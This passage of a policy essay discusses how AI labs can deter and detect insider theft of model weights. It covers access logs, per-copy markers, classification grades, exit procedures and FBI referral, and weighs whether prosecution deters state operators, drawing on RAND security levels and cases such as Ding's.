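| Fast referral to the FBI | Proves no element, but lets agents secure the suspect and the devices |
| Staff who know that cases are brought | Increases the risk people perceive, and undermines the excuse that they thought copying was allowed |

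RAND expects access logs even at its lowest security level, and records of every sensitive interaction at the next level up. The logs are much less useful in court if several people share an account. Precise times also matter, because the espionage charges against Ding failed over the dates of his uploads.

Someone like Williams, who could see all the logs on his company's network, may also be able to alter them. RAND's fourth level protects logs in hardware, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest storing the most important records on media that nobody can overwrite. They also recommend putting a unique hidden marker in each person's copy of critical data. If a copy appears outside the company, the marker identifies whose it was but doesn't prove that this person leaked it, because a colleague could have stolen it. Investigators therefore still need the logs.

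Labels work best if the lab uses them selectively and consistently, which Google had not done with the documents Ding copied. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose grades such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", based on the harm that disclosure would cause. An engineer who copies a file from the top grade will find it hard to claim they didn't know it was sensitive.

Confidentiality agreements can help a lab get a court order much faster, as xAI's agreement with Li did, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat them as a supplement to technical controls. An agreement's wording also matters because, under the DTSA, an employer that has not told an employee about the law's protection for whistleblowers cannot collect exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee. AI labs have another reason to include this notice, since some staff may want to report dangerous conduct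 to the authorities and should not have to wonder whether that counts as theft.

When someone resigns, the lab should search the logs before the person's last day. xAI found Li's alleged copying only after he had left. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend promptly cutting off access, collecting devices, confirming that the person has deleted company data from personal accounts, and reminding them of their continuing duties. Ding's case at Google shows that a signed form alone is a weak safeguard.

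A lab can prepare to refer a case quickly by deciding in advance who may call the FBI, whom they will call and how to preserve the evidence. Agents should be receptive, since the FBI's director, quoted by the Department of Justice, called protecting this technology "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". The lab gives up some control over the case, but working with the FBI can also bring warnings it would not otherwise get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have, and the FBI alerted General Electric to Xiaoqing Zheng.

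Training can correct the belief, which Ding may have held, that copying work files only breaks company rules. RAND's third security level includes telling employees that the lab monitors how they use the weights. The lab could also tell new staff about real cases, including small ones in which nobody sold anything. It should apply the same checks to everyone with the same access, or it may frighten people who have stolen nothing, as the China Initiative did.

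### The case for spending more on legal deterrence

Better technical security should make the law more useful, because states should then depend more on people who can be threatened with prison. At RAND's highest security level, a lab keeps its weights on a completely isolated network, except when they are in use for customers, and supervises everyone who has physical access. A foreign service that cannot hack such a network from abroad needs someone inside the building, whom the police can arrest. RAND's experts already agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

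Much of the money would be well spent even if it deterred nobody, because logs, exit reviews and trained investigators help a lab stop thefts in progress. Suppose a team of ten investigators costs $5 million a year and protects a model worth $500 million. The team pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of losing the model to an insider by one percentage point. Nobody has shown that such a team would achieve this, but it is a modest target for a company whose staff can reach its most valuable files.

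This is a reason to spend on detection and quick investigation, including more FBI agents who understand AI systems. It gives little support to raising maximum sentences, since judges rarely impose sentences close to the current maximums.

### The case for counting it as nothing against states

An AI lab should plan its security as if American law will not deter state operators, even if its planners think indictments have some effect. If that assumption is wrong, the lab will have spent more than it needed to, though the extra security also keeps out criminals. Wrongly relying on deterrence is worse, because the lab may lose its weights permanently.

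The best evidence that prosecution deters foreign state operators is the fall in Chinese hacking after the 2014 indictment of PLA officers, but no company could have known in advance that hacking would fall or for how long.

A lab should assign the law zero deterrent value only for operators abroad and for a state's decision to attempt a theft, not for the state's recruits in California, who can go to prison like anyone else. The US government may also have good reasons to bring charges that a lab should ignore in its own planning. Some of RAND's experts believed that no security system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. If they are right, sanctions and diplomatic pressure may be among the few ways to discourage such an operation, and only a government can apply them.
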